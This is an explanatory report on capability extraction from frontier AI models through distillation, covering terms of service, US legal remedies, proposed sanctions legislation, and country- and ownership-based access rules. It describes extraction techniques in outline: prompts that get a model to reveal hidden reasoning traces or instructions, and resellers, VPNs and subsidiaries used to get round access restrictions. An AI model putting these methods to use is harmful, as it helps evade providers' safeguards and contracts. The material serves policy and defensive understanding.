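# Terms of service, geographic restrictions and account controls against capability extraction from frontier AI models

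## What capability extraction is, and which controls apply to it

Capability extraction means obtaining an AI model's abilities through its answers, without taking the model itself. A developer sends many requests to a strong model (the teacher), stores the answers and trains another model (the student) on them. This training step is called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own models. The dispute concerns unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains on the outputs of a company's model without that company's permission.

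The companies with the most at stake are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to Claude, the GPT models and Gemini respectively. These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. In early 2026 all three companies published reports of Chinese developers extracting capabilities from their models, in Anthropic's case through thousands of customer accounts. Much of their defence consists of controlling who may hold an account, on what terms, and how much an account can obtain.

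### How answers become training data

Claude and GPT run in data centres, and a paying customer's software sends requests and receives answers through an API (application programming interface). The customer never receives the model itself. Companies count this traffic in exchanges, each made up of one request and its answer. For example, an insurer might send a claim form and receive a summary. The insurer needs to keep the summary for the service to be useful, and the technology does not prevent it from saving the exchange in a file with a hundred thousand others.

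Such a file can serve as a training set. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them and trains the student on the resulting pairs. Given a prompt, the student predicts the teacher's answer one token (a fragment of text) at a time. At each token, training adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the teacher's token slightly more probable. After enough pairs, the student answers new prompts much as the teacher would.

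Distillation got its name from a method that three Google researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, used in 2015. They trained students on the teacher's whole probability distribution, so a student learned both which label the teacher chose for a photograph and how much probability it gave to the other labels. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that a customer cannot do this through an API, because the API does not return the full distribution. He thinks "synthetic data" better describes what people now call distillation. Some APIs once returned probabilities for individual tokens, but many providers have restricted them because of the extraction risk, according to Libon and colleagues.

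### Answers, reasoning traces and grades

The simplest way to use a teacher model is to train a student to imitate its finished answers. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) cites Alpaca and Vicuna, two small open models, as evidence that a student can gain substantial abilities this way. But Lambert reports that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse.

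A student can also imitate the teacher's reasoning. Many current models write a reasoning trace, the working that precedes the answer, which shows the student how to break a problem into steps. Jiang tested how much written-out working helps, using 10,000 prompts and two small open models from the same family. A student trained on full responses solved 67.8% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 31.4% for a student trained on the answers alone. Removing the working did not lower scores on programming problems, perhaps because a finished program already contains most of the reasoning that produced it. The test was small, and it used ordinary worked steps rather than the long traces of a dedicated reasoning model, so the results are weak evidence of how much a student would gain from a frontier model's traces.

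OpenAI and Anthropic now show customers a summary of the model's reasoning trace instead of the original. Developers who want the full trace have tried to get the model to write it out again. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to write out step by step the reasoning behind a completed response.

The third use is grading. In reinforcement learning, the student makes its own attempts at a task, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more probable. A short program can grade a sum, but grading an essay or a research plan takes judgement, which a strong model can supply when given a written list of criteria. Anthropic says that accounts it traced to the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude in this way. The student can learn from a grade that is a single number,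 without ever seeing a solution by the teacher, so summarising the teacher's reasoning trace does little to prevent this use.

Lambert doubts that DeepSeek's grading requests fed a live training run, because the access was spread so widely across accounts. He also argues that most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into the student model's own attempts, which no other model can supply. A developer that uses another model for grading therefore still has to pay for the training.

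In practice, developers combine these methods. In a February 2026 letter, OpenAI told a US House committee that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces to multi-stage pipelines that combine generated data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences between answers. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter.

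### What sets extraction apart

Unauthorised distillation is less serious than stealing a model, though press reports often describe it as theft. To steal a model, an intruder has to copy the file that holds its weights. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) says this file is probably several terabytes for a leading model. Whoever holds it has the finished system and can run it, alter it or build on it. Toner, who heads a Georgetown University research centre and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the senators that distillation cannot provide the finished system. It supplies training material that lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of its own work, but the developer still needs a model to train, the computing power to train it and people who know how.

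Weight theft and capability extraction also call for different defences. A company protects weights by keeping intruders out of its computers. An extractor accesses the product the same way other users do, and receives what LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes as the kind of output a legitimate user could get.

Distillation is not improper in itself. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models to offer customers faster, cheaper models. A company can also license others to distil its models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body focused on frontier AI safety, mentions authorised distillation that adapts a model to a specialised field such as the life sciences. Academics routinely train on the outputs of commercial models, and Toner says that people in the field largely accept this so long as the result does not compete commercially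 with the teacher. Lambert suggests that using any synthetic data from a model one does not own is arguably distillation. All of these cases involve much the same steps, but they differ in whether the teacher's owner agreed and what the student is for.

From the outside, heavy ordinary use is harder to distinguish from extraction. Anthropic lists the hallmarks of extraction as massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training a model. A firm that sorts a million customer letters with Claude would meet the first two, so only the third separates it from an extractor. Applying the third takes judgement, because good training material for a coding model looks a lot like the work of a busy software company.

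### Why companies object

The first complaint is about money. Frontier models are expensive to develop, and Anthropic argues that a competitor can use distillation to acquire the same capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost. The developer loses even more if the distilled model is then sold against the original at a lower price. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its work. The complaint is awkward because, as Computer Weekly notes, many people accuse these same companies of having trained their own models on other people's data without permission.

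Companies also argue that safeguards are lost in distillation. A provider trains its model to refuse certain requests, such as help with a biological weapon, but a student that sees only examples of good code has no chance to learn those refusals. The Frontier Model Forum says that distillation may copy core capabilities "without necessarily replicating" the safety measures. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites the company's own research, in which a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges had little to do with either subject. The student's developer can add its own safeguards, but the first company can't control whether it does.

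Anthropic also warns of national security risks. It says that foreign developers could pass unprotected capabilities to military and surveillance agencies, and that extraction undermines US controls on the export of advanced chips. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory in September. Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026) reports that the agencies call distillation a "legitimate and useful technique" in AI research but object to the way Chinese companies practise it.

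Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard method. In talks with the US Commerce Department, they said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times. Some American specialists accept that extraction happens but question how much it matters. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep pace, and Lambert would not call it a crucial factor in the later stages of their training.

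### What one request reveals

Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt that it had seen extractors use repeatedly. The prompt begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and requests insights grounded in real data, with complete and transparent reasoning. A bank or a hospital could send exactly the same prompt, and many probably do. Full reasoning makes the answer better training material, but it also makes the answer easier for an honest analyst to check.

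A prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of it arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Some extraction requests can be recognized on their own, such as attempts to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning, and Anthropic has built classifiers (programs that sort requests into types) to catch those. Most can't, and Jiang observes that a distillation query looks the same at the API as a legitimate one. The provider also can't see what happens to an answer after it is sent, so it has to look beyond the single request to the customer and the customer's other traffic.

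### Five things a provider can do

A provider's terms of service, the contract that every customer accepts, can ban the use of the model's answers to train a competing model. The provider can impose this ban without knowing who the customer is, but to enforce it, the provider must learn the customer's identity and how the answers were used.

A provider can exclude whole groups of customers. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The provider needs to know where a customer is and who owns it to apply such restrictions.

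A provider can ask customers to prove their identity. Anthropic says it can demand verification when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and that it bans accounts that fail. Verification requires the provider to establish which real person or company is behind an account. This matters a good deal when extractors buy access from proxy resellers, which sell access through accounts they control.

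A provider can detect extraction in progress by searching its traffic for suspicious patterns and for accounts that act together. It then needs to know whether several accounts serve one operator, which it can infer from shared payment methods or synchronised timing without learning the operator's name.

Finally, a provider can limit what an account obtains by capping the number of requests, summarising reasoning traces, withholding token probabilities, or altering the output text to make it less useful for training. Applying these limits to everyone requires no knowledge of the customer, but it also restricts honest customers.

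Libon and colleagues describe an extractor by its query budget (how many requests it can make), its data budget (how many distinct prompts it has) and its interface profile (what the API accepts and returns). These categories help show where each measure takes effect. Exclusion, identity checks and detection reduce the query budget by making accounts harder to get or quicker to lose. Returning summaries and withholding probabilities change the interface profile. None of the five measures does much to reduce the data budget, because a developer that has written a good set of prompts still has it after the provider closes its accounts, and can start again with new accounts. Caps on requests also depend on detection, because a limit of a thousand requests a day does little to stop an operator with a thousand accounts unless the provider can tell that the accounts belong together.

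## What the terms of service forbid, and what a breach allows

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all ban customers, in their terms of service, from training competing models on their models' answers. Differences in wording affect which customers are in breach and what a provider could recover from them.

OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 2025 covers businesses and API customers, while its *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, cover individuals. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* showed no effective date in November 2026, but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, lists a version from June 2025. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 23 March. SpaceXSI, the maker of Grok, was formerly called xAI. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers date from 27 October.

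| Contract | Training on outputs | Collecting outputs and passing on access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, businesses | No models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services", except some classifiers | No extraction of data "other than as permitted through the Services"; no resale of accounts, sale of API keys or shared logins |
| OpenAI, individuals | No "models that compete with OpenAI" | Users may not "programmatically extract data or Output" or share accounts |
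| Anthropic, businesses | No access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | No resale without approval; no support for a third party that attempts any of this |
| Google, Gemini API | No "models that compete with the Services" | No attempt to "extract or replicate any component of the Services"; Google's general API terms also apply |
| SpaceXSI, businesses | No training of "foundation models, large language models, or other artificial intelligence systems" unless the order form allows it | Customers may offer access only as part of their own product, and may not share logins with unauthorised people |

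SpaceXSI has the broadest ban, which covers every AI system, whether or not it competes with Grok. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* applied to products "similar to or competitive with any Service" and did not allow customers to "distill model behavior". The other three companies' bans apply only to competition, but none of their contracts defines it.

Under the same contracts, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI assign ownership of outputs to the customer, and Google says it won't claim ownership. An extractor with an account in its own name may therefore own its training data, and has only promised not to use it in a particular way.

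By contrast, when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it published the weights under the permissive MIT licence and told API customers that they could use outputs for fine-tuning and distillation.

### Classifiers, datasets and firms that never signed

An insurer might have an OpenAI model label 50,000 claims as urgent or routine, then train a small classifier on the labels so that it no longer pays OpenAI to label each claim. OpenAI's business agreement expressly allows this, exempting models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data" so long as the customer does not distribute or sell them. If the insurer later licensed its classifier to other insurers, it would lose the exemption and would have to argue that a claims sorter does not compete with OpenAI.

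Google's terms contain no such exemption, so the insurer would need that argument from the start. SpaceXSI forbids the classifier unless the order form permits it. Anthropic's position is less clear, because its contract forbids only competing products but also incorporates a separate Usage Policy. The 2024 version of that policy listed training an AI model on Claude's prompts and results as an abuse of the platform and didn't mention competition, so its literal wording covers the insurer.

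A university that collects 100,000 answers and publishes them as a dataset is a different case, because it doesn't train a model itself. If it used a script to collect them from ChatGPT, it broke the ban on automated extraction in OpenAI's terms for individuals. Collecting the same answers through the API looks like ordinary use. OpenAI's business customers must also stop their "End Users" from training competing models, but the agreement defines an End User as someone who uses the customer's account or application, which doesn't cover a stranger who downloads the dataset.

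Anthropic's customers may not support a third party's attempt to build a competitor, but a university that publishes outputs with no particular third party in mind can plausibly deny doing so. SpaceXSI's terms are stricter here too, because customers may not "permit any third party" to train on outputs, and offering outputs for unrestricted public download looks a lot like permission.

A firm that downloads the dataset and trains on it has not accepted the provider's terms. A contract binds only the parties to it, so the provider has no contract claim against the firm. The provider could try to show that the firm induced the university to break its contract, but it would have to prove that the firm knew about the contract and intended the breach, which is hard to prove when anyone can download the file.

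The argument is more promising against a developer that pays a proxy reseller for access. The reseller has accepted the terms and plainly breaks them, while the developer may never have opened an account. The provider has a case if it can show that the developer knew about the ban and paid the reseller to get around it, but it first has to identify the reseller's customers.

### Closing the account

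A provider can close an account without going to court, proving a loss or knowing the customer's real name. Anthropic may suspend a customer once it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the restrictions, and it excludes liability for any loss the suspension causes. OpenAI tries to warn business customers first but may skip the warning where necessary. SpaceXSI normally allows at least two business days to fix a breach, though not after repeated material violations. Individuals who think OpenAI has banned them by mistake can appeal to its support team.

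A suspension stops the extractor from getting new answers but leaves it with those it has already collected. Neither OpenAI's business agreement nor Anthropic's contract expressly requires a banned customer to delete its outputs or a model trained on them. Anthropic's contract requires each side to destroy the other's confidential information on request, but it classes outputs as the customer's confidential information, so the duty to destroy them falls on Anthropic.

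The training ban may not outlast the account. Both contracts list the provisions that survive termination, and neither list includes the restrictions on use. Anthropic adds a catch-all for any provision that must survive to serve its purpose. Its ban also depends on why a customer accessed Claude, so an extractor has broken it before the account closes. OpenAI's list has no catch-all, so a customer that collected answers, left, and only then decided to train a competitor could argue that the ban no longer applied. OpenAI would presumably reply that the customer received the outputs subject to the ban.

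### Suing for breach of contract

Breach of contract is a provider's simplest claim against a customer it can identify. The provider has to show that the customer accepted the ban and broke it, but not that the outputs were secret or original. US courts have enforced comparable promises. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld a licence that barred buyers of a telephone directory on CD-ROM from using it commercially, even though copyright did not protect the listings.

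Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) gives reasons why an AI company might do worse. One is preemption. The US Copyright Act prevents states from creating their own equivalents of copyright, and contract law is state law, so a court may dismiss a contract claim that amounts to a complaint about copying text.

Henderson and Lemley think this rule probably applies to AI outputs, even though the Copyright Office does not treat text without a human author as copyrightable. They point out that facts don't originate with humans either, yet facts in a literary work fall within the scope of preemption. No court had directly decided the question for machine-written text when they wrote. If they are right, a provider can neither claim copyright in its outputs nor use a contract to create a similar right.

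One case they cite is *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against a company that scraped and sold public posts. X does not own its users' posts, and the judge objected that it was using its terms to create a private copyright system over them. An AI company that assigns outputs to its customers is in a similar position. The comparison isn't exact, because Bright Data sold copies of the posts, whereas a distiller uses answers to build a competing product. A term that forbids building a competing product is less like copyright than one that forbids copying.

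California law, which governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for most customers, restricts agreements that restrain competition. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that judges should assess such restraints between businesses by whether they are reasonable. A provider could argue that its ban on using its models to build competing products is modest, because customers can still compete using other data. A customer of Anthropic could answer that the ban covers any "competing product or service", even one that copies nothing from Claude.

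A provider that wins on these points still has to prove its losses. An extractor that paid the normal price has already covered the cost of its answers, so the main loss is the sales that went to the student model. To measure that loss, the provider has to separate the effect of its outputs from that of the extractor's own data, engineers and computing power. Toner and Lambert both doubt that distillation explains most of the Chinese developers' progress, and a defendant would cite them.

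The contracts may then limit the award. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with no exception for breaking the training ban. A developer that spent $200,000 on Claude in that period and built a product worth $20 million could argue that it owes at most $200,000. OpenAI's business agreement, by contrast, allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the use restrictions, and it removes the cap on damages for wilful misconduct.

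Anthropic could try to avoid its own cap on damages by alleging fraud or another wilful wrong. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. The decision left caps in place for ordinary breach of contract, so Anthropic would need to show a wrong beyond the breach itself.

Both companies can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, which avoids the question of damages. Claims for money mostly go to a private arbitrator, after a settlement attempt of 45 days under Anthropic's terms and 60 under OpenAI's. Arbitration has an advantage against a Chinese company because China has joined the New York Convention, which in principle obliges its courts to enforce foreign arbitral awards, but China has no equivalent treaty with the United States on court judgments.

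But an award is only useful against a party that has assets, and the name on the account may belong to a reseller or to no real person. In a US court, a provider can sue an unnamed defendant and demand records from payment companies. This works less well when the records are abroad or the payer is an intermediary.

Evidence of extraction can also be deleted. SpaceXSI offers an API with zero data retention, which means it deletes prompts and outputs within an hour of completing a request and keeps no copies, even for safety purposes. If an extractor used that service, SpaceXSI would have trouble showing afterwards what the extractor had asked.

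### Copyright, trade secrets and computer misuse

Copyright would bind even a firm that never agreed to the terms, because it applies to everyone, but US law requires a human author. If a court did find a human author for a model's output, it would more likely be the customer who wrote the prompt than the company that trained the model. OpenAI and SpaceXSI have also assigned their rights in the output to the customer. Anthropic assigns its rights "subject to Customer's compliance" with the terms, so it could claim that an extractor never received them, though this would help only if Anthropic had any rights to assign.

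Distillers would also use the AI companies' own arguments against them. The companies defend training on other people's books and articles as fair use, which needs no permission. In June 2025 a federal judge agreed that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, although he did not excuse its library of pirated copies. A distiller accused of copying Claude's answers would rely on that ruling.

Trade-secret law fits an extraction campaign better. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act counts misrepresentation among the improper ways to acquire a secret, and a developer that opens accounts under false names misrepresents who it is. The volume of requests can also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to harvest insurance quotes from a public website could amount to taking the secret database behind them, even though anyone could request a single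 quote.

It is difficult to identify the secret, because a provider sells its models' answers to the public, and Anthropic has agreed to treat them as the customer's confidential information. The act also permits reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. OpenAI's business agreement forbids reverse engineering and defines it to include "model extraction or stealing attacks", but it is unsettled how far a contract can make a method improper when the act permits it.

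Hidden reasoning traces are probably the best candidate, because a developer that tricks a model into writing one out has obtained something the model's provider tried to keep secret. This argument would be much harder to make against a student model trained only on finished answers.

The main US law on computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer did not violate it when he searched a database he was entitled to use, even though his purpose was forbidden. A customer with a valid account who uses a model's answers in a way the terms forbid is in much the same position.

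The claim is stronger once the provider has banned someone. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company had broken the act by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. An extractor that returns under new names after a ban has done something similar. The provider would have to link the new accounts to the banned operator and usually show at least $5,000 in losses, which can include the cost of investigating the intrusion but not sales lost to a competitor.

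### Has anyone sued?

Henderson and Lemley wrote that, as of December 2024, AI companies had not tried to enforce these restrictions. The public accusations of February 2026 were not made in lawsuits either. Computer Weekly reports that Anthropic used a blog post to accuse DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of violating its terms, while OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in its letter to the House committee. There may have been claims that never became public, because arbitration is usually private.

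A related dispute reached court in February 2025, when OpenEvidence, which runs an AI assistant for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence alleged that someone at Pathway had used another person's medical credentials to gain access and then prompted the system to reveal its hidden instructions. The complaint relied on trade-secret and computer-misuse law as well as contract law. The case is only a partial guide to distillation disputes because it concerned a model's instructions rather than the use of its answers as training data.

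The legal obstacles explain some of the reluctance to sue, but companies may also want to avoid losing a test case, which would create a public ruling that a training ban was unenforceable. Without such a ruling, the ban probably still influences customers who have lawyers and a reputation to protect, though it has much less influence on someone who opened an account under a false name and expects to lose the account.

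### What governments could add

A government can punish an extractor without proving a breach of contract or measuring a loss. The US government has two main tools for this. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified US goods and technology. The Treasury's financial sanctions can freeze a target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with the target.

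Congress began to consider using both against extractors in April 2026. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft by Representative Bill Huizenga that would direct the government to identify offenders in China and Russia and prompt it to consider penalties. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of extractors and authorise sanctions against them. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios issued his memorandum the next day, which committed the administration to share information and coordinate defences. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a public statement about sanctions and Entity List designations.

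In August, Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a stricter bill. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, would give Commerce 180 days to identify foreign extractors and the networks that supply them with accounts. Commerce would publish a list of the extractors. Within 210 days of the act becoming law, it would also have to add the organisations it had identified, and any subsidiaries that they own at least half of, to the Entity List. The President would have to block the property of everyone identified, unless he certified to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest. Commerce would handle the export controls and the Treasury the financial sanctions, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).

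The bill's definition of a "model extraction attack" would give the companies' terms much more force than they have now. It covers unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, if the extractor evades access controls, uses false credentials or violates terms that specifically prohibit such training. The bill doesn't require the terms to be enforceable in court, so a company would not first have to overcome Henderson and Lemley's objections.

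A company that broadened its terms would therefore also broaden the conduct that the government could punish. Under SpaceXSI's current wording, a foreign university that trained a small classifier on Grok's answers could meet the definition, even if it never meant to compete. The bill covers foreign persons from any country who carry out an attack. Commerce might well decline to pursue such a case, but the text does not rule it out.

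Proof would also be easier than in a lawsuit, because the U.S. Senate bill lets officials infer an extractor's purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match between the traffic and another model's development schedule. The bill also covers foreign resellers who knowingly give prohibited users access. Contracts are hard to enforce against these resellers when they are beyond the reach of the courts. The bill exempts services that disguise a user's location to support free expression, if that is all they do.

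Officials would still need to know who was behind the accounts. Much of that information would come from the AI companies, which could choose whether to take part. Commerce could not publish their confidential evidence without permission, so outsiders might see a company's name on the list without being able to check why it was there.

The penalties would also affect some targets more than others. A Chinese developer that sells abroad or relies on American suppliers has a lot to lose, although export controls already restrict its access to advanced US chips. A small reseller with no property in the United States could close and reopen under another name.

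The Senate bill has a useful sponsor in Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee (Senator Andy Kim, *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill*, 2026). The bill's last recorded action was its referral to that committee on 5 August (GovInfo, 2026). Even without the bill, Commerce can add organisations to the Entity List and the President can impose sanctions under a 1977 emergency-powers law. The BLADE Act would make these steps mandatory, subject to the waiver.

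## Restrictions by country and by ownership

The training ban and the proposed US penalties apply to people who have already obtained a model's answers. Companies use rules about country and ownership to stop some of those people from getting an account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of supported regions, the countries and territories where they permit use of their models, and all three lists omit mainland China. Anthropic also refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies in other countries, while OpenAI and Google have sold to several.

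### Location, registration and control

A provider can check where a request comes from, where the customer is established, or who controls the customer. The request's origin is the easiest to check. Every request arrives with a network address, and commercial databases match most addresses to a country, so a program can check each request. The country code of a customer's telephone number is another clue to location.

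A network address identifies only the last machine that forwarded the request. If a user in Shanghai connects through a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server elsewhere, the provider receives that server's address. A company that runs its software on a rented server in Tokyo appears to be in Tokyo, wherever its engineers are. Telephone numbers are also weak evidence of location, since people keep them when they move and can obtain foreign ones.

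A provider can check where a customer is established using the billing address, the country of the bank that issued the payment card, and the company's registration or tax number. These are harder to change than a network address, but they reveal little about a foreign parent. If a Chinese company sets up a subsidiary in Singapore, the subsidiary can honestly present genuine Singaporean documents.

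To check who controls a company, a provider has to consult shareholder registers, annual reports and ownership databases. Some jurisdictions keep their registers private, and a nominee can hold shares on someone else's behalf. Registers also usually omit the private agreements that can let a minority shareholder control a company. A developer who signs up online with a card may never tell the provider anything about ownership.

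Whether a control rule covers a company also depends on the rule's wording. Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and foreign funds hold many of them. A rule based on the parent's place of incorporation or its shareholders' nationality could fail to cover Alibaba, but a rule based on headquarters would cover it because Alibaba runs its business from Hangzhou.

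### OpenAI's block on traffic from China

OpenAI's best-known regional measure restricted access by location. In June 2024 it told developers in China by email that it would start blocking their API traffic on 9 July. China had never been a supported region, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) described the block as enforcement of an existing policy. According to Yicai's *US OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China*, OpenAI then supported 188 countries and regions, but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao.

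Developers in mainland China and Hong Kong had been reaching OpenAI through proxies and servers abroad, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*. Blocking traffic by its apparent origin doesn't stop requests that appear to come from elsewhere, so the block mostly affected developers who connected directly or sometimes failed to hide their location.

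It also confused some customers who wanted to comply. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received OpenAI's warning and tried to block the offending traffic, but could not work out which of several API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software) had triggered the warning.

The block also left an official route open. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, said at the time that nothing had changed for its eligible customers in China, so an eligible Chinese business that lost its OpenAI account could still use the same models through Microsoft.

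### Anthropic's ownership rule

In September 2025, Anthropic began restricting access by ownership as well as by location. Its terms already prohibited use in unsupported regions, but companies from those regions were still getting access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The new rule excludes any organisation controlled from an unsupported region through its ownership structure, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

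Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. The first is that China and similar states can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of their managers' wishes. A subsidiary in another country is exposed to the same pressure through its parent. The second is that such companies could distil Claude to compete with American and allied firms. The first reason would apply to a Chinese-owned hotel chain as much as to an AI developer, which helps explain why the rule covers every industry.

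The word "indirectly" can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Luxembourg holding company, which owns 60% of a Dublin software firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Shenzhen company 36% of the Dublin firm, which is below the threshold. But the Shenzhen company can outvote the other shareholders of the holding company, which can outvote the other shareholders of the Dublin firm, so in practice the Shenzhen company controls both. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method of calculation. Since Anthropic's stated concern is control, tracing control through each company fits the rule better than multiplying the stakes.

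The announcement also sets out no procedure for checking ownership. Anthropic could easily spot a subsidiary that carries its parent's name, but it would have more trouble with one that has an unrelated name and a local director, unless it asked for company records or noticed something suspicious in the firm's traffic.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked this estimate. Anthropic had reported annualised revenue of more than $5 billion that August. If the executive meant an annual loss, $200 million would have been about 4% of revenue, which is noticeable but affordable.

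Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked on AI at international firms in China, told AFP that no major US AI company had imposed a formal, public ban of this kind before. He expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest, because many of the affected groups already used Chinese technology.

### Customers on cloud platforms

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their cloud services. Anthropic (2024) already limited Claude on Google's Vertex AI platform to supported regions, but those terms did not mention ownership. The 2025 rule also applies to excluded companies that buy access through a third-party cloud provider, as Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports.

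Anthropic depends on cloud companies to enforce its ownership restrictions. The cloud company normally bills the customer and holds its business details, so it is better placed to see who owns the account. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* relays allegations that several Chinese companies, including TikTok's developer ByteDance and the payments company Ant Financial, kept using Claude despite the ban. They allegedly did so through routes that included overseas subsidiaries and Microsoft's Azure. Anthropic responded that it was expanding its detection systems and closing accounts that broke the rules.

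Anthropic's revised Supported Regions Policy, which the company calls a clarification, took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it excludes any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. The 50% threshold in the 2025 announcement referred only to ownership by companies. The revised policy also covers ownership by individuals, so a Dublin firm that belongs to one investor living in Shenzhen is now clearly excluded.

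Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on the same day, expressly applies to customers of cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to users of other companies' products that contain Claude. In *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, the Russian newspaper Kommersant links the change to Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, before which the company reportedly wants to remove customers who violate its regional policy.

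### Where OpenAI and Google differ

The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google had confirmed supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* notes that the sales were legal. Since they made these sales, neither company can have been applying a general ban on Chinese-owned customers of the kind Anthropic has.

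The report attracted attention because all three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of businesses that it considers Chinese military companies. The list, which press reports call a blacklist, restricts the Pentagon's own purchasing and does not stop OpenAI from selling to Alibaba. Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) explains that the Defense Department generally may not sign procurement contracts with listed companies or the entities they control.

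OpenAI can still exclude a particular group of companies. After the Financial Times contacted it, OpenAI said it had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba the month before, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. This case-by-case approach lets OpenAI keep the revenue from Chinese-owned businesses that cause it no concern. But OpenAI needs a reason to act against each group, and by the time it has one, the group may already have collected many answers.

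EconoTimes reports that from 20 November 2026 OpenAI also requires approval for third-party platforms that connect users directly to its models. These platforms must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. This addresses a weakness in regional rules, because a provider that sells through an intermediary may see only the intermediary's location and company records.

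Neither Amazon nor Microsoft appears to have published an ownership rule of its own like Anthropic's. Both sell models from several developers, so a Chinese-owned business could be eligible for one model on a cloud platform but not for another on the same platform.

### How the rules apply to particular customers

A software company in Singapore might be wholly owned by a parent in Hangzhou. If its staff work in Singapore, its registration is genuine and it pays from a local bank, it passes any check of location or establishment. Anthropic's rule still excludes it because of its parent. OpenAI and Google could accept it, although OpenAI's suspension suggests that the company would have had difficulty in mid-2026 if its parent was Alibaba.

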